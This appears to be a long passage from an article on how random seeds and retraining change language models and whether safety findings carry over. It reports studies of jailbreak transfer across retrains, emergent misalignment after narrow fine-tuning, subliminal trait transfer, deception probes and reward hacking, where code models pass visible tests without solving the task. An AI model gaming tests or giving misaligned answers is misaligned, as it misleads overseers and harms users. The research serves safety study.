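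On the standard test, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two runs gave the same answer to about 93% of the questions. McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on shared words will predict that it does. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs; guessing would give 50%.

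The runs were fairly consistent on five of the six main groups of test sentences. They differed widely only on the sixth, where the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. The seed affected how heavily a model relied on the shortcut, but no seed removed it, since even the best run was wrong on a third of the swapped sentences.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that these differences correspond to separate regions of the weights. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, they measured the loss along straight lines between pairs of the same 100 models. The loss stayed low between models that relied on word overlap, and between models that resisted it, but rose between models from different groups. The larger group took some account of sentence structure, while the smaller one treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words.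 They also found similar clusters in models that judged whether two questions were duplicates.

Reordered neurons can't explain the difference in behaviour. The clusters became more distinct during fine-tuning. Some models near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, while those well inside either cluster moved further in. This is some of the best evidence for path dependence in a language model, though only for fine-tuning. The clusters did differ somewhat in their ordinary test scores.

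### When seeds split between two rules

Small models trained from scratch show more clearly what makes seeds split. Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers on the bracket task, with one to three layers and 15 seeds per setting. All reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. On strings where the rules give different answers, most models fell into two clusters, one for each rule. One-layer models never learned nesting, while deeper ones could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the seed. Models in a third, small cluster based their answers on the first bracket alone. They can't have used that shortcut on ordinary strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong.

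Li and colleagues could often tell which rule a model followed without showing it any strings on which the rules disagreed. Some attention heads distinguished positions where too many brackets had closed from other positions, and models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule. But when Li and colleagues replaced the models' attention patterns with uniform attention, models with the most common type of these heads followed the nesting rule more often, so the heads had also been interfering with it.

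The same intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, so removing a component and testing the model on familiar inputs may reveal little about what the component does on unfamiliar ones. This caveat applies to the comparisons of heads in the previous section, which mostly used ordinary text.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) studied models that turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right with a grammatical rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary, or a word-order rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the grammatical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but the word-order rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

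All the questions in training fitted both rules. The models also learned to copy statements, and Qin and colleagues varied which ones. All 50 seeds failed to learn the grammatical rule when none of the statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", but most seeds learned it when all of them did. With a mixture, many runs kept switching between high and low accuracy on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Others settled on one rule or the other, and all of these ended close to 0% or 100% accuracy on those sentences. The mixture acts much like the small bias in the pitchfork equation, since it changes the share of seeds on each branch.

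Adding variety to the data at first made retrained models less alike. When the copied statements had fewer than five sentence structures, models memorised the structures and training was stable. With 5 to 20 structures, runs were unstable and seeds disagreed. With about 50 or more, nearly all the runs settled on the grammatical rule.

### Why an average can hide two clusters

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that such clusters explain some of the abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They trained transformers of several sizes to add numbers, with 200 seeds per size, and tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes, some runs did well and others failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose fairly smoothly with size, apart from a jump at the smallest depth that could do the task. But a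 researcher who trained only one model per size could see a sudden leap if the run at one size happened to fail and the run at the next size succeeded.

Suppose that ten seeds of two recipes score as follows on a test of unfamiliar inputs.

| Recipe | Scores (%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 64, 66, 68, 69, 70, 70, 71, 72, 73, 74 | 69.7 | 3.1 |
| Two clusters | 1, 2, 3, 97, 98, 98, 99, 99, 100, 100 | 69.7 | 46.7 |

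Every run of the second recipe scores more than 27 points above or below the recipe's mean. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation would put about a quarter of runs above 100%. If a paper gave the standard error instead, it would print 70 ± 15, which looks like ordinary noise. The median is 98, which gives no sign of the failures. A more useful summary is that seven of the ten runs succeeded, with an average of 98.7%, and the other three averaged 2%.

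Using fewer seeds makes this worse. If 70% of runs succeed, a team that trains three models has a 34% chance of seeing only successes and reporting about 99% with almost no variation. Even if a team trains ten and seven succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

*Below the Noise Floor* (2026), a study of small models trained to imitate larger ones, gives a standard deviation of 48.7 for one setting with three seeds, one of which scored 0.9%. The standard deviation would be the same if the other two runs both scored about 85% or if one scored about 85% and the other 0.9%, so it can't show on its own whether the method usually works or fails. The paper describes its three-seed figures as preliminary.

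Some apparent clusters come from the scoring. If a test counts an answer as right only when every digit is right, a small difference in skill can look like success versus failure. Zhao and colleagues checked this by measuring the test loss, which has no such threshold, and still found two clusters. The training loss formed only one cluster, so the usual training curves would not have revealed the split.

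They found the same pattern in a larger language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Retraining it from scratch 80 times would have taken too much compute, so they reset its last attention layer and output layer and continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. When 5% of the mixture was exam questions, most versions scored near 0%. At 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more, and above 20%, every version scored around 25% or better. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the models in the lower cluster had failed to relearn the answer format. That difference in behaviour is less interesting than a difference in knowledge or reasoning would be.

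### Fifty pretraining runs

None of these experiments retrained a general language model from scratch. The largest public set of such retrains is *PolyPythias* (2025), for which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained 45 new models, nine seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the original Pythia models, there are ten runs per size. Each seed changed both the starting weights and how the training text was shuffled into batches. The Pythia comparisons in earlier sections rely on runs like these.

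At a given size, most of the runs reached similar accuracy on standard tests and improved at similar times. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment, and the probes' accuracy changed in much the same way during training in every seed. Because they fitted new probes to each model, this result shows that every model contained the information, but not that the models represented it in the same form.

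The individual answers agreed less well. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. On two science tests, kappa was about 0.5 from step 10,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. If chance agreement is 25%, this means that two seeds gave the same answer to about 62% of the questions. The levels-of-description view predicts this combination of similar averages and different answers.

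Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, were outliers whose training loss spiked and whose accuracy suddenly dropped. *PolyPythias* tracked summary statistics of the weights, such as their average size and spread, and used them to sort each run's checkpoints into five states. The outliers left the normal sequence of states well before their test scores fell. This could in principle give an early warning, but predictions of a run's final score became reliable only with data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

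### Whether output distributions converge

A model's chosen answer hides how confident it was. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, therefore compared all the probabilities that five seeds of each PolyPythias size gave to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

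where $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ are the probabilities that two models give to token $s$. It is zero if the models agree exactly. If only two tokens are possible, and one model gives them 50% each while the other gives them 90% and 10%, it is 0.51.

Models trained from different seeds went through four phases. For about the first 16 steps, they all gave nearly equal probability to every token. They then became more alike until about step 256, as each learned how common the tokens are. Until about step 2,000, they grew less alike while learning to use context, even though every model kept getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ones ended training about as far apart as they had started.

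Agreement between models before training is a demanding standard, because untrained models agree only in that none of them favours any token. Still, the late convergence in larger models supports the convergence view. Fehlauer and colleagues note that it begins at about the time induction heads form, and suggest that these heads may stabilise training. The learning rate stops rising and begins to fall at around the same time, which could also stabilise training.

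Convergence also varied by type of token. Models trained from different seeds grew more similar on common tokens and on words such as "the" and "of", but differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they differed more at the end of training than at the start. Rare tokens have little effect on an average over ordinary text, but they include names and technical terms, which often contain most of the information a reader wants.

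Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, used a coarser measure and found much stronger agreement. They compared models' predictions with simple word statistics at more than 1,400 checkpoints. Every model's predictions first tracked how common each word was, then how often it followed the previous word, then the previous two, and so on. Word frequency, these sequence counts and similarity in meaning to the surrounding words explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities.

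They also trained six seeds each of a transformer and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of any two of these models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across architectures. This is compatible with Fehlauer and colleagues' result because correlation ignores differences in overall confidence, and these models had far less training than the finished Pythia models. The shared phases show that language models learn the same simple statistics in the same order, but they are much weaker evidence of how a model behaves when those statistics don't help.

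### Differences that appear only after fine-tuning

Two pretrained models may also seem alike until they are fine-tuned. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained a six-layer transformer from 278 seeds on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The pretraining data didn't include the cities' coordinates, so each model had to learn a map from the statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used four cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

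The final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. The 27 models with the lowest loss included just two of those 15, so choosing models by loss would have missed most of them. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model with different seeds usually made much less difference.

The poor models' low accuracy seems to come from their internal representations. Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate the layer-5 activations of one of the best models, which raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%. Training a poor model to imitate the good model's outputs left it at about 7%, even though the two then agreed more closely on ordinary text. When Yang and Park repeated the activation training with 274 different models as teachers, better teachers generally gave better results, so the benefit didn't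 come just from replacing one representation with another.

These models behaved almost identically but differed internally in a way that affected what they could learn next. Yang and Park could not identify which property of the map makes it good, and no simple measure of its geometry predicted the outcome well. They also taught the public Pythia seeds facts about invented people, cities and countries. On questions that required combining two facts, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across seeds at 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% at 410 million.

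### Whether scale and data shrink the differences

Some results suggest that larger models differ less across seeds. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models converge more, and all 80 versions of Zhao and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored around 25% or better on the mixture that split the smaller model's versions. The larger model was also trained for five passes through the data instead of two, so size may not be the only reason. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the overall benefit of the method was similar for 3-billion-parameter models trained from three seeds, though one secondary measure got slightly worse in one seed.

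Other results, however, suggest that larger models vary more across seeds. The PolyPythias outliers were both at the largest size, and Yang and Park's Pythia seeds were further apart at 410 million parameters than at 160 million. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation in test accuracy was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Some of this variation was chance due to the limited number of test questions. With that part removed, the estimated standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08, so nearly all the variation between runs of the larger model was a real difference in skill. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy still varied greatly across eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the order of the data was fixed.

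The question-formation task suggests one reason for the conflict. Zhao and colleagues' three-layer models clustered around 70%, apparently because they were too small to apply either rule consistently. Most of the six-layer models reached 100%, but some scored 0%. Extra capacity can therefore lead different seeds to follow different rules, where smaller models all applied the rules inconsistently. Still larger models might all behave alike again, but only if something in the data or training favours one rule.

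More training data does not always reduce the variation between seeds. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted language models to recognise speech and compared their error rates for different groups of speakers. The variation between seeds grew by 37% when the training speech increased from 100 to 460 hours. With 960 hours, the seed's influence weakened in most comparisons, but the larger set also included less clean recordings, so the variety of the data may have mattered as much as the quantity.

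Choosing a good seed only partly solves the problem. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studied image networks for which software can prove that small changes to an input won't change the answer. For handwritten digits, the seeds that did best on one test set also tended to do best on another, with correlations of at least 0.966. For pictures of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.311.

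If scale makes an unwanted outcome rarer without eliminating it, researchers also become less likely to see it. Ten runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level, and researchers rarely train a large model that many times. The study with 3 billion parameters could run three seeds only for its most important setting.

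## Whether safety findings survive retraining

Safety researchers usually study one trained model, but the version in use a few months later may be a later checkpoint of the same run, a new fine-tune of the same pretrained model, or a retrain from scratch.

The kind of finding matters too. The table gives what the evidence supports in each case.

| Finding | Later checkpoint of one run | New fine-tune of a shared model | Retrain from scratch |
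|---|---|---|---|
| Probe or steering vector | May work unchanged over a short interval; refit after a long one | May work unchanged if the fine-tuning data are similar; test it first | Refit, or try a fitted rotation |
| Named circuit | Test the same components again | Test the same components first, then search | Search again |
| Behavioural test result | Repeat the test | Repeat the test | Repeat the test |

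### Jailbreaks on retrained models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same jailbreaks work on retrained models. They started with 75 one-billion-parameter models that another team had pretrained, using three seeds for each of 25 data mixtures. They gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automated judge labeled each answer as a refusal or not.

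For each pair of models, Chang and colleagues correlated the share of non-refusals across prompts. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each share, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, they divided each correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}$, where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the two models' reliabilities. A model's reliability measures how well the shares from half of its answers agree with those from the other half, adjusted to the full 20. In one group of pairs, the correction raised the correlation from 0.932 to 0.985.

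| What two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 |
| Data only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Changing the seed for safety training hardly affected which jailbreaks worked, but changing the pretraining seed affected this almost as much as changing both the pretraining seed and the data. This difference between the two seeds' effects appeared with all 25 mixtures, and for one mixture it also appeared in models with 150 and 300 million parameters.

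Reusing the seed made the models only slightly more similar. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, with identical starting weights and the same data order. After safety training, models from different runs among these three had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a run. Even the two repeats on the same kind of hardware reached only 0.851. Small GPU rounding differences seem to be enough to change which jailbreaks work.

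Individual attacks carried over better than rankings of attacks. The prompts that most often broke one model broke a model retrained from scratch only about 7% less often. But the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when only the safety-training seed changed. A successful jailbreak is a useful warning about a retrained model, but developers can't assume that blocking the old model's worst attack will block the new model's.

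The data mixture accounted for 49% of the variation between models in how often they broke overall, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%.

The judge made many mistakes, mostly by counting refusals as compliance. It put the average rate of non-refusal at 53%, which fell to 28% after Chang and colleagues corrected for its errors. Two models that write nearly identical answers could also receive the same wrong label, which would make them look more alike than they are. When two of the researchers labelled answers from four models themselves, sharing a pretraining run still raised the correlation by 0.156, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294. The effect is probably real, but its size is less certain than it appears in the main table.

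The paired models also differed very little in their safety training, whereas developers who fine-tune a model again often change the data as well as the order of the examples. And pretraining doesn't always matter more than fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues cite work on BERT in which changing the fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement on task predictions than changing the pretraining seed.

### Later checkpoints of the same run

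A later checkpoint can still use different internal coordinates. McCann fitted a rotation between step 3,000 and the final step of a Pythia-70m run. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.8, about half that of a random rotation. That distance implies an average cosine of about 0.72 between a direction at step 3,000 and its counterpart at the final step, which was too low for an SAE to work without the rotation.

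In McCann's smaller bracket-matching model, an SAE moved unchanged between steps 30,000 and 58,000 still explained 0.90–0.95 of the variance. A tool may therefore keep working for a while late in training, but researchers have to measure how long.

Retraining can also change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found changes in safety between training stages of the open model OLMo 3. The stages used different data and objectives, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which branches of one pretraining run differed only in the last 1% of their tokens, yet refused different requests after identical later training.

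### Emergent misalignment across fine-tuning seeds

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the data contain nothing harmful. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small language models on two sets of ordinary instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and gave them 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models fulfil more of these requests in every combination. The size of the effect varied. In the most extreme case, the share of requests fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds, which reflects randomness in the answers as well as in training.

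In emergent misalignment, narrow fine-tuning causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to give harmful answers to questions that weren't about code. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for this effect in 12 open models with two fine-tuning seeds each. They rated answers from 0 to 10 for alignment and compared each model fine-tuned on insecure code with one fine-tuned on secure code. Two models showed a statistically significant difference with both seeds, and three with only one.

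| Model | Drop in alignment, first seed | Drop in alignment, second seed | Significant with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second seed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second seed |

Counting significant results exaggerates the difference between the seeds. Llama's drop of 0.99 with the first seed doesn't count as emergent misalignment, but Qwen3-235B's drop of 1.02 does. All five models became less aligned with both seeds, but the size of the drop varied a good deal, and Llama's doubled from one seed to the other.

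The timing of misalignment also varied. It usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task, so Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the last safe checkpoint was at step 8 of 40 with both seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who found step 24 safe in the first run and stopped there in the second would have released a misaligned model. Developers who follow the advice would therefore need to find the safe stopping point again for each run.

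Other results suggest that the outcome of a fine-tuning run depends more on the data than on the exact course of training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset, and none produced a strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. By contrast, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data.

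A single misalignment rate also leaves out much of what a developer needs to know. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mix of insecure code and harmless examples. The model appeared aligned on the standard questions but misbehaved when the instructions resembled its coding data, and it misbehaved more as the share of insecure code rose. Developers who retest a fine-tuned model should therefore include prompts that resemble its training data.

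### Directions and heads shared by fine-tunes

A safety team might hope to find a direction for misalignment in one fine-tuned model and use it to monitor or correct others. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that directions from models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had cosine similarities with each other mostly above 0.8. The datasets, made by Edward Turner and colleagues, contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations.

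*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found comparable agreement between datasets with similar formats, but not between advice datasets and code datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and the same material rewritten as code | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.46 |
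| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.04 |

The Olmo model fine-tuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the one found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Removing a random direction as a control would show whether the insecure-code direction had a specific effect or whether removing almost any unrelated direction would do the same damage.

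These comparisons change the training data, so they don't isolate the effect of the seed. If directions agree across models trained on different sets of bad advice, they will probably also agree across seeds when the advice is the same. But two models that a researcher would call misaligned may still have different directions.

Components can also recur. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared three fine-tunes of one 3-billion-parameter model, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the model towards its misalignment direction, and three heads were in the top five of all three fine-tunes. Random selection would put an average of about 0.001 heads in all three top fives, though heads close to the layer used for the ranking may have had an advantage.

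Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for medical advice, 51% to 13% for finance and 42% to 11% for sports. The shared heads were also partly interchangeable, since putting one fine-tune's head outputs into another restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the preference for misaligned answers. Each dataset had only one training run, so the experiment can't measure how much the heads vary between seeds.

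Much of this agreement probably comes from the shared pretrained model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the relevant directions in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same text twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. The differences in its activations gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and these sets overlapped strongly.

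Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while removing these directions from its activations. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero across three seeds, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model made it misaligned without any fine-tuning. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the method isn't yet a practical safeguard. But these findings explain why three published fine-tunes of the same model shared a direction with a cosine of 0.90, against 0.11 expected by chance. Fine-tuning seems to use directions the model already has, and a model retrained from scratch would have its own directions.

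### Why a shared starting point matters

Subliminal learning is another effect of a shared starting point. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. For example, a "teacher" model that likes owls writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned on those lists comes to prefer owls too. They found that misalignment can also pass this way, even after they filtered the data. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

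A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that the teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher acquires its trait by moving a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction $\Delta$. The student then learns to copy the teacher's outputs on some unrelated inputs. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how the outputs on those inputs change with the weights. To a good approximation, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $\varepsilon J\Delta$, and gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$. Comparing this with the teacher's direction gives

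$$\Delta\cdot\big(J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever inputs the experimenter chose. If both steps are small and the teacher acquired its trait by a gradient step that lowered some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged. If the student starts from different weights, most of the difference between their outputs comes from the different starting points, so the argument fails.

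Cloud and colleagues also tested small networks for recognising digits. A student that copied just the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise, learned to recognise digits only if it had the same starting weights as the teacher. A different seed alone can therefore prevent this kind of transfer. Even with shared starting weights, the effect doesn't occur in every language model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found only one open model that reliably acquired the intended preference this way.

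A shared start also helps interpretability tools transfer. For example, Connor Kissane and colleagues transferred SAEs from base models to their chat versions. McCann's bracket-matching models are another example, because their seeds shared fixed input and output weights. A steering vector that changed a model's estimate of bracket nesting depth worked almost as well in other seeds, probably because the shared output weights fixed its direction. A second vector needed about four times the strength in other seeds, and a third lowered their accuracy at a strength that had no effect on the original model.

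### Refusal directions and deception probes

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controlled whether it refused a request. The same direction should not control refusal in a model retrained from scratch, because a random rotation in 512 dimensions would typically leave it with a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 to the new model's refusal direction.

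A fitted map may solve this problem. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) mapped refusal directions between three pairs of different models. Removing the mapped direction weakened refusals much as removing the model's own direction did, while removing a random one did not. If this works between different architectures, it should also work between two seeds of one architecture. Researchers still have to test the result, because a map that matches general activity may miss rare kinds of refusal.

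Deception probes have the same difficulty with coordinates, and they also need examples of deception for training and testing. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B and showed that the probes could detect deception in situations unlike those in their training data. Because this result comes from a single model, it doesn't establish that the same probe would work after retraining. The procedure for making the probe is more likely to carry over than the probe itself.

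### Whether test models resemble ordinary ones

Most evidence about emergent misalignment comes from models fine-tuned on a single kind of data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* gives a reason to doubt that such models are representative of ordinary training. It examined 33 of them, fine-tuned from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The method subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of unrelated web text and averages the difference over 10,000 samples.

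Adding this difference back to the activations made the models write text like their fine-tuning data. For example, a model that had learned false facts about baking began to include recipes in unrelated answers. Compared with an AI agent that could only chat with the models, an agent with access to the differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning and over 30 times better at identifying details.

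The likely cause is that the training examples all have something in common, so the model learns a constant shift that it applies everywhere. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the shift, though the model sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well.

A large constant shift could also make different fine-tunes look more alike than they would after ordinary training. The high cosines between misalignment directions would then exaggerate how well safety tools carry over. Researchers could check this by adding varied data to the fine-tuning and measuring the cosines again. They would need to test for misalignment in several contexts, because *Conditional misalignment* shows that adding harmless data can hide the behaviour on standard questions.

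### How much a clean set of retrains establishes

Suppose that a share $p$ of all retrains would have some serious fault, and that a test always detects it. The chance that $n$ independent retrains all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the results at the 95% confidence level:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Retrains with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
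|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Large models take too much compute to train that many times. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, each taking about 15,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 59 runs would take about 885,000 GPU-hours.

Running more tests on one model can't replace retraining it. Suppose that 20% of retrains are faulty, and that a faulty one misbehaves on 1% of prompts. A team that runs 1,500 tests on one model has an 80% chance of finding nothing, because that is the chance that its model is sound. If the team runs 300 tests on each of five retrains, the chance of missing the problem falls to about 35%.

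Chang and colleagues' figures show the same limit in real models. Estimating a data mixture's average non-refusal rate from one model gave a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, and using three pretraining runs reduced it to 1.99. The shares of variance they report imply that repeating only the safety training on one pretraining run could not bring the error below about 2.7 points, however many repeats were done. Ten fine-tunes of a shared model therefore count as only one run for questions about pretraining, though they count as ten for questions about fine-tuning seeds.

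*SHARD* (2026), which trains models to be both safe and helpful, handles this distinction well. Retraining every model with several seeds would have cost too much, so the paper measured how the results varied when one trained model answered the same prompts five times. It states that this doesn't replace training with several seeds.

Variation between runs can reverse a conclusion. *Why2Speak* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on two objectives, with three seeds for each. For one objective, a measured effect was 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 across the three seeds, and each value was statistically significant within its own run. Anyone who trained only the second seed would have reported a significant effect with the opposite sign to the average.

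*hacktrace* (2026) gives results for ten seeds in each of two settings. The models learned to write code, and some learned to pass the visible tests without solving the task, which is a form of reward hacking.

| Outcome | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 7 | 2 |
| Honest | 1 | 7 |
| Training collapsed | 2 | 1 |

If these shares are accurate, a team that trained one model per setting would have a 38% chance of seeing no difference in hacking and a 6% chance of seeing the difference reversed. Even ten seeds leave some doubt, because a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the settings were equally prone to hacking.

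A developer who can train a large model only once can still test that model directly, because the retrain bound applies only to claims about other models trained with the same recipe. The developer can also repeat the stages that take less compute, such as safety training, with several seeds, and retrain smaller versions from scratch to see which findings vary. Some faults may appear only at full size, so small versions are better for finding unstable results than for proving that a result is stable.

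### What official rules accept

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers rely partly on an earlier assessment. For a given risk, a new model can count as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model if it meets three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, the new model must score no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks (apart from negligible differences), and there must be no known difference between the models that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk. If all three hold, the developer doesn't have to arrange an independent external evaluation of that risk.

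A retrain from scratch could easily meet these conditions, since it has the same architecture and similar scores. But Chang and colleagues' models show that such a retrain can be vulnerable to different attacks. The condition about known differences doesn't cover differences nobody has looked for. A short test of which prompts each model refuses would reveal more than an average score, since Chang and colleagues could identify a model's pretraining run 98% of the time with 50 random prompts.

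AI developers' own policies have often tied new assessments to growth in capability. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) or after six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these policies. A retrain of the same size wouldn't by itself have met either compute threshold. Such thresholds make sense for catching increases in capability, but less sense for catching changes in a model's safeguards.

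Under US rules for AI medical devices, a manufacturer can instead ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes together with the original device. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will retrain and test the model, and what risks the changes may bring. If a retrained model passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. Testing each new version fits the evidence on retraining better than exempting versions that are similar to one already tested, though it works best when developers can say in advance what a failure would look like. That is easier for a device that detects tumours than for a general-purpose language model.

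### Whether to reuse findings or start again

Safety findings are worth carrying over because much does recur after retraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions weakened safety in all of Fraser and colleagues' combinations, and the most effective jailbreaks lost only about 7% of their success when the model was retrained from scratch. Starting over each time would take effort that could go into looking for new problems. Researchers can at least use a misalignment direction or a list of important heads from a previous fine-tune to decide where to look first.

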